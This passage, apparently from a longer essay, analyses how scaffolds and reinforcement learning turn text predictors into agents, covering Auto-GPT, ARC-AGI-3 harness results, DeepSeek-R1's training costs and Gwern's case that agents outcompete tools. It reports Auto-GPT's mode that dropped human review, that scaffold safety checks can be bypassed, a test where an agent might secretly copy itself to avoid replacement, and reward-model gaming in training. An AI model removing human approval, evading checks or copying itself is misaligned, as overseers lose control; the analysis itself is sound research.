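Auto-GPT, an open-source program that became popular in 2023, dropped the examples. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) says such agents receive only high-level goals at the start, with no step-by-step guidance from people. According to *DANA* (2024), the program has the model write a list of tasks, then carries them out by calling the model again, running Python code or using other tools. When a task can't be done right away, the program breaks it into a list of smaller ones.

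The forum post *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster* reproduces the developers' description of a GPT-4 program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". The program also had a "continuous mode", which ran without the user's authorization and which the developers did not recommend. Karnofsky had relied on a person reading each recommendation before anyone acted on it, but Auto-GPT let users turn that review off.

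The program performed much worse than its description suggested. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people, such as finding how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial according to a government website. Level 1 questions take up to about 5 steps, Level 2 questions between 5 and 10, and Level 3 questions any number. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

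| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with tools that a person chose for each question | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

Auto-GPT correctly answered one of the 245 Level 2 questions and took an average of 11.7 minutes per question, compared with 10.5 for people. Across all three levels, it got 4.7 percent right and GPT-4 alone got 4.2 percent, so the scaffold added almost nothing. Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, thought the way the program called GPT-4 might be partly to blame.

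*DANA* reports that Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops, and *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* lists a lack of long-term memory and limited text length among such agents' weaknesses. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey, says that agents of this generation had no good way to recover from errors or check their work. When an agent can't do either, its errors compound over a long task.

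### A hundred lines of Python

Researchers then built scaffolds for particular kinds of work, above all programming. In 2024 the team behind SWE-bench, the collection of real software bugs from which Brown and colleagues drew their test, released an agent called SWE-agent. The team later asked how much of it was necessary. PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*, the project's page in the Python package index, describes a successor that the developers call 100 times simpler. Its core is about 100 lines of code, plus a little more to connect it to a model and a computer, and it fixes over 74 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that people have checked. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) explains that the agent's only tool is bash, the standard command line, and that it finds the commands by searching the model's text.

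SWE-bench uses the loop to compare models because it is simple and is thought to give no model special help. The bugs come from public software, so newer models may have been trained on some of the fixes, and the 74 percent figure may overstate their ability.

Other developers did the opposite. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, which has separate agents for planning and execution, assigns different models to five roles, summarizes old text as the history grows and keeps a memory between sessions. Bui uses *harness* for the code that runs the agent once it is assembled, but many developers now use the word for the whole scaffold.

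OpenDev also has five layers of safety checks, including a list of forbidden commands and requests for the user's approval. Like the audited scaffold in Bengio's design for Scientist AI, these checks work only while whoever runs the model keeps them in place. Anyone with access to the model can avoid them by using the hundred-line scaffold instead.

On tasks of moderate length, simple scaffolds seem to have caught up. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 165 of the GAIA questions with two scaffolds. One got 50.3 percent right for \$110 and the other 49.7 percent for \$74. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4 in the cheaper scaffold raised the score to 64.8 percent, so the model mattered far more than the scaffold. The developers of mini-swe-agent claim on the project's page, *mini-swe-agent*, that it beats Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI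 sell, on a benchmark called DeepSWE. An independent comparison with the same model in each scaffold is needed to test this claim.

Long tasks are still hard for agents. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models in the same scaffold on chains of up to 20 subtasks, each depending on earlier ones, and found that success fell sharply as the chains got longer. Most failures came at the end, when the agent had done the work correctly but delivered the wrong result. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a simulated startup for a year, over hundreds of turns. The scaffold cut off old text, so agents kept only what they had written on a scratchpad, and scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. Stronger models may simply take better notes, but the result is consistent with memory being the most important part of a scaffold on long tasks.

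### ARC-AGI-3: one model in two harnesses

The clearest evidence on memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every game, and the score compares the player's number of actions with the number people needed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced the poor results of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to the official harness. The model writes out private reasoning before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarizes old text instead of dropping it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model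 produced a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's next flagship both ways on games it doesn't publish. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for each level of reasoning a user can request. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations.

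| Reasoning requested | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | \$26,000 | \$17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | \$41,000 | \$19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | \$48,000 | \$19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | \$38,000 | \$21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | \$50,000 | \$23,000 |

The headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are each harness's best result and come from different rows. The most surprising result is the gap of over 60 points in the bottom row, because with no reasoning requested, there should be little private reasoning to preserve. So the way the adapter handles the rest of the history probably causes much of the difference, although ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

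TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement in the model.

Neither harness searches over possible moves. When ARC Prize gave Astra a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code, the model wrote its own planners. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, deal with moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. Together, these programs make up a world model and a search. DeepMind's engineers had to design those parts for MuZero, while PRO-LONG's builder supplied only a place to run them.

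A company that sells scaffolds has claimed even more for them. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the company's SDK, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. The company measured the result itself, possibly on an easier set of games, such as the public ones.

### What a scaffold adds to a pure predictor

These results overstate what a scaffold would add to a pure predictor, because nearly all the models in them had already been trained to act. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits reinforcement learning as well as training on text. OpenAI also explains that it trains its models with their reasoning kept and long conversations summarized, so the Provider Adapter harness recreates Astra's training conditions. The 37-point gap between the two headline scores therefore measures how much worse a trained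 agent does in a poorly matched scaffold, and doesn't show how a base model would do in either harness.

ReAct comes closest to a test on a base model. Google trained PaLM to predict text, and the paper doesn't discuss any further training. If there was none, a pure predictor with two examples in its prompt completed more than half of the household tasks. But the tasks were short and set in simulated worlds with a fixed list of actions.

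Yao and colleagues also tested PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters on the Wikipedia questions. When these smaller models had only examples in the prompt, the loop was the worst of four prompting methods. After the models were fine-tuned on 3,000 successful transcripts from the large model, the loop became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model also did better than the large model, nearly nine times its size, did with any prompting method.

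A clean test would run a current base model and its fine-tuned version in the same scaffold on the same long tasks. Such tests are hard to find, partly because the leading companies rarely give anyone access to their base models. Until someone runs one, the safest reading is that anyone who can send text to a model can build a scaffold with very little effort, and that most of the ability it brings out on long tasks comes from earlier training in how to act. If a developer withholds that training, the user gets something more like PaLM in a text game than like Astra.

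### Measuring safety with and without a scaffold

Developers usually test a model's safety by asking it questions directly. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether the scores change when the model runs inside a scaffold. Six leading models answered questions on social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the plan in advance and treated differences of up to two percentage points as negligible.

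ReAct and a scaffold with several cooperating agents each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, which is within that limit. The third scaffold, *map-reduce*, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and has another copy combine the replies. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

Most of this loss probably comes from the form of the question. Splitting the question removed its multiple-choice options, so the copies answered an open question, and the last copy had to match their replies to options they had never seen. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing the format of the same question moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. Part of that gap comes from grading, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others.

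The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. One model's result would not have predicted the other's, so Gringras concludes that each combination of model and scaffold needs its own test. He used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build most of the study's software, and asks for an independent team to repeat the study.

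The type of scaffold accounted for 0.5 percent of the variation in Gringras's results, against 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. But his models only answered questions, and scaffolds may matter more when a model can act. He cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for agents in physical settings, in which the design of the agent affected safety more than the choice of model did.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to what an agent will do. A typical test tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would learn of the replacement from an email, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a folder of deployment files, and nobody would point out that it had a choice. It would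 also be able to copy itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. If they are right, a developer could question a predictor thoroughly, publish good scores and still have little idea how it would behave once a customer ran it in a loop as an agent.

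## Fine-tuning: DeepSeek-R1 and the price of turning a predictor into a problem solver

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, whereas a scaffold lets the model act without changing them. Like best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning starts with many attempts and a scorer, but it uses the scores to update the parameters, so the finished model doesn't need the scorer.

### Rewarding a base model for right answers

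DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a predictor trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on good answers written by people. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped that step because they suspected that human examples would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

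The training repeated four steps.

1. *Ask.* A program puts a question from mathematics, programming or logic into a template, which describes an assistant that reasons first and then answers.
2. *Sample.* The model writes 16 answers, each up to 32,768 tokens long.
3. *Score.* Ordinary code compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's program on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to answers that mark off the reasoning as the template asks. Nothing scores the reasoning itself.
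4. *Update.* The training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so.

For the update, DeepSeek compared each answer with the others to the same question. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the others earn 0 (leaving aside the format reward). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training then changes the parameters to increase

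$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\bigr) - \beta\, \text{KL}$$

where $\rho_i$ is how many times likelier answer $i$ has become since the model wrote it. The clipping removes any gain from making a good answer more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely in one go. The last term penalizes distance from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slows the model's drift from the base model without limiting how far it goes. A quantilizer's limit, by contrast, stays fixed.

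If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 16 answers will include a correct one only 1.6 percent of the time. The predictor must therefore already be able to solve some of the problems.

DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, producing about 5.3 million answers in all. The score on the 2024 AIME, the high-school contest on which sharpening a base model's answers had done little, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking a majority vote among several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model also learned to write much longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. Guo and colleagues describe this as self-evolution, citing a sudden increase in the word "wait". But they also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both the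 score and the length of the answers jumped at that point, so the longer limit probably explains some of the change.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have already learned some problem solving from them. DeepSeek therefore repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the same contest, against 7.9 percent for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Leaked questions can't explain all of the results either. R1, which DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, averaged 11.3 of 15 points on the 2025 AIME, which was held after R1 was trained. Human participants averaged 6.2.

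R1-Zero is no longer a predictor. V3-Base writes a line of algebra because it is likely to come next, while R1-Zero writes it because similar lines have led to right answers. The mathematics questions had a fixed answer key, so no reward for them depended on what an answer caused in the world. A ban on rewarding real-world consequences would therefore not, on its own, prevent this training, even though the training teaches the model to choose its steps for the results they lead to.

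### What DeepSeek paid, and what it left out

R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed Chinese with English and followed instructions poorly. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on more examples. The supplement gives the cost of each part, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of the base model. Both use a rental price of \$2 per hour for an Nvidia H800 chip.

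| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | \$5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | \$238,000 |
| Fine-tuning V3 as a chat model | 5,000 | \$10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | \$202,000 |
| Creating example data for R1 | 5,000 | \$10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | \$82,000 |

The first three rows add up to the \$5.576 million that DeepSeek reports for V3, and the last three add up to the \$294,000 it reports for R1. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 3.8 percent as many chip-hours as pretraining, and all three R1 stages together took about 5.5 percent.

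The reported chip-hours are believable. DeepSeek ran R1-Zero on 512 chips for 198 hours, or 101,376 chip-hours. It pretrained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would take 54 days to supply 2.66 million chip-hours, consistent with its statement that the work took less than two months. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours for training the base model, based on the model's size and the amount of text. At that paper's lower rental price, however, the training costs only \$2.9 million. The dollar figures therefore depend heavily on the assumed rental price, but the ratio between the two models' chip-hours doesn't.

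Both totals leave out a lot. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and neither figure includes salaries. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The R1 figure excludes the base model, of course, but also the trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek mentions without a price. The supplement describes other work that the table doesn't count:

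- Reinforcement learning on a 7-billion- and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer.
- A scorer for individual reasoning steps turned out to be hard to train and open to exploitation, and it added too much computation.
- Tree search in the style of AlphaGo failed to improve the model over repeated rounds. The number of possible continuations was too large, and the network that valued unfinished answers was hard to train.

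A ratio between two incomplete figures could be wrong in either direction. If V3 really cost \$100 million and R1 cost \$3 million, fine-tuning would have cost 3 percent as much as the base model. If the research behind R1 cost \$30 million, the figure would be 30 percent. But somebody who wants to copy the method doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments, because DeepSeek published what worked. The headline figure of \$294,000 is therefore a better guide than DeepSeek's full bill to how easily other people can add a planner.

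Many people pay nothing, since R1 is an open-weight model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, users had downloaded it 10.9 million times by the day the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*.

The method failed on small models but worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, which suggests that most of the problem-solving ability comes from the predictor. Qwen2-Math-7B is an exception among small models, perhaps because its developers had already trained it for mathematics.

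### A thousand worked examples

A user can spend even less by copying a model that has already learned to reason. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The result, s1-32B, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 percent. They also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of two problems out of 30.

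DeepSeek tried two other routes with the same family of models, and the scores on that contest give a rough comparison.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning | 2024 AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 1,000 worked solutions (s1) | 50%, or 57% with forced extra reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 800,000 examples generated with R1 | 72.6% |

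Muennighoff and colleagues began the s1 experiment with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, which its developers had already trained to answer questions. The experiment therefore can't show how much the model learned from text and how much from that later training. This weakens the conclusion *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws from s1, that the ability to reason is latent in pretrained parameters.

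*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that Google's Gemini wrote the first set of worked solutions and that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the set for a later version, s1.1. Training a model this way relies on a stronger reasoner that another developer has already paid to build. That makes fine-tuning very cheap for a developer who is catching up, but we can infer little from it about the cost of surpassing every existing model.

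### Whether the training adds ability or draws it out

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, a developer that publishes the base model and withholds the further training has held back very little, because anyone with a good scorer could reach the same answers by sampling from the base model. The developer has held back more if the training creates new abilities.

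Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), argue for the first view. They find that the base model already sometimes wrote the lines of reasoning that the trained model produces. As training continued, the range of problems the model could solve often narrowed. Six popular training methods performed about equally well, and none came close to making full use of the base model.

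Training can raise a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts. Training raises its success rate on the first to 60 percent but lowers its rate on the second, which needs an unusual approach, to 0.1 percent. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does much better overall. With 64 attempts at each and a perfect checker, the base model solves each problem 96 percent of the time. The trained model almost always solves the first but solves the second only 6 percent of the time.

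Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked inside the models instead. They studied nine pairs, each a base model and the reasoning model made from it. Four of the reasoning models came from reinforcement learning alone, four had copied R1's solutions, and one had done both. The method had three parts:

1. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result, going back to an earlier step or setting a subgoal, using patterns in the model's internal activity.
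2. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activity that made it produce that behaviour when they pushed the activity that way.
3. They let the base model solve problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which push the base model received.

They then measured how much of the gap between the two models, in the share of problems solved, this hybrid closed. For the models trained only by reinforcement learning, it closed about 76 percent on average, with pushes on only 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. For those that had copied R1's solutions, it closed 11 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas copying a stronger model adds new ones. Yue and colleagues also found that copying can add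 new patterns of reasoning.

The hybrid needs the trained model to decide at every step when to steer the base model, so someone with only a base model can't use it to avoid the training. A large part of solving hard problems is knowing when, and not only how, to check a result or abandon an approach.

Yue and colleagues' test has a weakness too. Almost any text has some small probability under a language model, so what matters is how many attempts it would take to produce it. A Go program that plays at random will sooner or later play a perfect game. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, yet its 40 days of training clearly did more than draw out an existing ability. Likewise, a base model that writes a solution once in a million attempts contains it only in a sense that is of little use to someone who can make a thousand attempts.

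*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, claiming that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, which generally means moving from easier tasks to harder ones. The update rule suggests why this could work. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will rarely solve it in a batch of 16, so ordinary training teaches it almost nothing about that problem. If easier problems first raise the rate to one in 20, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds and gives the model something to learn from. Repeating this many times could take a model far beyond where it began, as repeated search and training did in Go.

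I think the two sides are mostly describing different amounts of training. A short run on a good base model probably makes it more reliable at things it could already sometimes do, while a long run on steadily harder tasks may well add abilities that no practical amount of sampling from the base model would have found.

### Solving a posed problem and pursuing a long goal

An AIME problem is a short task with a single correct answer. The solver needs no information beyond the question, and a mistake only makes the answer wrong. Someone running a company or repairing a large program has to find out what the problem is, act, see what happened and recover from mistakes over days or months.

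DeepSeek's training did much less for work of the second kind. R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators. R1-Zero scored twice as high as V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, on the AIME, but the two differed by about one point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |

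Guo and colleagues attribute the weak result on software to a lack of training. Checking whether a repair works takes so long that they did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. They thought environments for training a model to use tools would not be hard to build, and other developers have since built some. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that LG's EXAONE-4.0 learned partly from long tasks in which it used tools and saw the results of its actions.

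Few public figures exist for the cost of such training, but a rough calculation shows why it should be much higher. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers cost about 4 cents each. When the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested GPT-4.1 on GAIA questions, each attempt cost between 45 and 67 cents. At those prices, 5.3 million attempts would cost \$2.4 million to \$3.5 million, roughly half the cost of pretraining V3. At \$1 per attempt, they would cost about as much as the pretraining. A typical GAIA question takes a person only about ten minutes, and an attempt at a task that takes a skilled person a week would cost far more than \$1. These are the prices customers pay, which include the seller's profit, and a developer might need fewer attempts. But long tasks give the model less to learn from, because a week of work may end in a single reward.

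Reported spending on reinforcement learning has already risen since R1. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spent about \$530,000 on it for its model M1, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), almost twice what DeepSeek reported for the whole of R1. The money paid for 512 chips for three weeks. MiniMax had first trained M1's predecessor on another 7.5 trillion tokens. At V3's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, that would have taken 1.35 million chip-hours, and the reinforcement learning used about a fifth as many. M1 uses more parameters for each token than V3, so its pretraining may have taken more chip-hours, which would make the fraction smaller.

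R1 and M1 both date from 2025, and neither comes from a leading American laboratory. A developer that applies reinforcement learning to long tasks at scale, as OpenAI appears to do for models such as GPT-6 Astra, could spend at least as much on it as on pretraining. The \$294,000 figure is therefore good evidence about the cost of making a predictor solve contest problems in 2025, but poor evidence about the cost of making one a capable agent in 2026. If leading laboratories do spend that much, outsiders can't easily replace the training a developer withholds, unless another developer sells or publishes a model they can copy.

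Long-term goals also lack correct answers to check against. Where ordinary code couldn't check R1's answers, DeepSeek trained a reward model to judge how helpful they were. With too much of this training, R1's scores from the reward model kept rising while its results in programming contests fell, as with the small reward models that Gao and colleagues tested. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. A company's profit is harder to game than a reward model, but companies report it once a quarter, and a developer can't run the same company 5.3 million times to train a model.

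## Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools, and the record since

How easily people can add a planner to a predictor matters only if enough of them want one. In 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that nearly everybody would. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies to proposals like Karnofsky's, in which an AI recommends and people act. Gwern's economic argument is that requiring a person to approve each action slows a system down, so rivals that drop this requirement will win. The intelligence argument is that a system that chooses its own data, computation and experiments will also predict better than one that doesn't. If only the economic argument is right, a developer that sells a pure predictor will lose the customers who want things done, and if both are right, it will also lose those who only want forecasts.

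### A person as the slowest step

Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole process. If a part takes a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If the person overseeing the program accounts for half the delay, making the program faster can never more than double the speed of trading. For example, if the program and the person each take one second per trade, a trade takes two seconds, and a faster program can't bring that below one.

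| Program | Time per trade with the person | Overall speed-up | Time per trade without the person | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 2 s | 1 | 1 s | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 1.1 s | 1.8 | 0.1 s | 11 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 1.01 s | 1.98 | 0.01 s | 101 times faster |

As the program improves, the firm gains less from improving it further and more from removing the person. Gwern argues that the firm eventually benefits from replacing the person, even with an AI that is worse in many other respects. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect something similar across the economy. If AI does most mental work cheaply, the tasks that still need people may become bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate them too.

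People can also add errors. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the program proposed moves and the players picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that people who only supervise lose the skill they would need to notice a mistake.

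Under Amdahl's law, however, how much a person limits the speedup depends on their share of the total time, which is tiny in much work. If a drug takes ten years to develop, a week spent reviewing an AI's choice of molecule adds 0.2 percent. A trading firm could have a person check only one trade in ten. With the program 100 times faster, the average trade would then take 0.11 seconds, 18 times faster than at the start, but nobody would check the other nine. Where cases are separate, as with insurance claims, a company can hire more reviewers, so wages would limit it rather than speed.

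Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's argument that agents will be more intelligent than tools starts from the fact that some data are much more informative than others. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a seal fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. She will need about 2,000 tests to narrow it down to one degree if she picks temperatures at random, but only 10 if she always tests the midpoint of the remaining range. Gwern applies the same reasoning to photographs. A classifier trained on 99 dogs and one cat would improve much more from another cat than from another dog, so it should be able to request another cat.

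Some things can hardly be learned from a passive record. A log of random movements by a robot arm will contain almost no successful grips, because gripping takes a long series of precise movements. An agent can instead try its best guess, see how close it came and adjust. Experts, meanwhile, avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their actions don't show what happens after one, and a predictor trained on those records may be badly wrong outside routine situations.

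Gwern uses "action" very broadly, though. He includes attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input, and learned settings for the speed of training. Attention doesn't compare possible actions by their results, so it isn't a planner in the sense used here. Every transformer uses it, including base models that only predict text. A developer that withholds the planner can therefore still get many of the gains he describes.

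The engineer's halving routine has the goal of narrowing the range, but a predictor trained on its ten results need not have a goal. A builder can use a planner to collect data and still publish a system that only predicts. The case is different when a system trains on its own results, as AlphaGo Zero did.

Gwern concedes that more agentic systems are harder to engineer, can take much more computing to train, and sometimes need more data. He claims that they eventually perform better than tools, and that the gap probably grows as tasks get harder.

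### The superset proof

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent that takes no action except to communicate behaves exactly like a tool. So the set $T$ of things a tool can do lies inside the set $A$ of things an agent can do, and for any score $V$,

$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi)$$

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best behaviour in each set, which training may not find. Gwern therefore adds two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and enough time left for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses.

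The second condition can fail easily. Suppose a system earns its owner \$10 a day by reporting forecasts. Acting on the forecasts instead has a 10 percent chance of earning \$12 a day and a 90 percent chance of earning nothing. The system tries this for a day and goes back to reporting if it fails. Over $H$ days, the trial's expected gain is $0.1 \times 2H$ dollars and its expected loss is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ dollars, so it pays only if the job lasts more than 45 days. An ideal agent that knew these odds would skip the trial on shorter jobs and match the tool, but a real agent also has to learn the odds.

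I would add the condition, which Gwern doesn't state, that $V$ has to measure what the owner cares about. If $V$ measures only trading profit, the agent's advantage may come from a plan that crashes the market, and the proof doesn't show whether the owner is better off.

The proof also does not establish how large the advantage is. Gwern acknowledges that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that the best agent and the best tool are equally intelligent.

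### Replies from Barak and Drexler

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, takes roughly that position. He agrees that people will build agents and that agents are useful, and he doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. He disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. He describes GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a text predictor that took 99.9 percent of the computing, with a light adapter that makes it a useful chatbot. He argues that developers can train a predictor on static data in trillions of steps, but that nobody could do that by having a model act and waiting for a reward each time.

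The strength of this argument depends on how long each action takes. A million copies of a model, each acting once a second, would complete 3.6 trillion actions, the number Barak uses, in six weeks. If every action were a three-hour task, they would need about 1,200 years.

Reinforcement learning has needed far fewer attempts than that, about 5 million for R1-Zero. It also took a large enough share of the computing for R1-Zero and MiniMax's M1 to make Barak's 99.9 percent out of date, though the predictor still took most of the computing in both cases. Developers also continue to treat prediction as a measure of progress. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published a record over time of how well its base models predict text, and has suggested using it to track how fast AI is advancing.

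Barak's reply weakens Gwern's claim that agents are more intelligent than tools, but it doesn't support withholding the planner as a way to make AI safe. If most of the ability is in the predictor and it needs only a light adapter to act as an agent, other people can easily add one.

Drexler's alternative to one general agent is many AI services, each of which does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and hands over the result. When people need something new, developers use AI to build another service. Gwern links to Drexler's report and summarizes it as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

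Drexler seems to have been right that AI would be given bounded jobs, but wrong that separate systems would do them. Companies mostly give agents bounded work in particular departments, but the same general model does nearly all of that work, with a different scaffold or prompt for each job. The step from a narrow service to a broad agent is therefore much shorter than it would be if each service were a separate system.

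### From chat to agents

Developers have moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to users who want agents and investors who are excited about them. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who forecast in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around the "age of AI agents".

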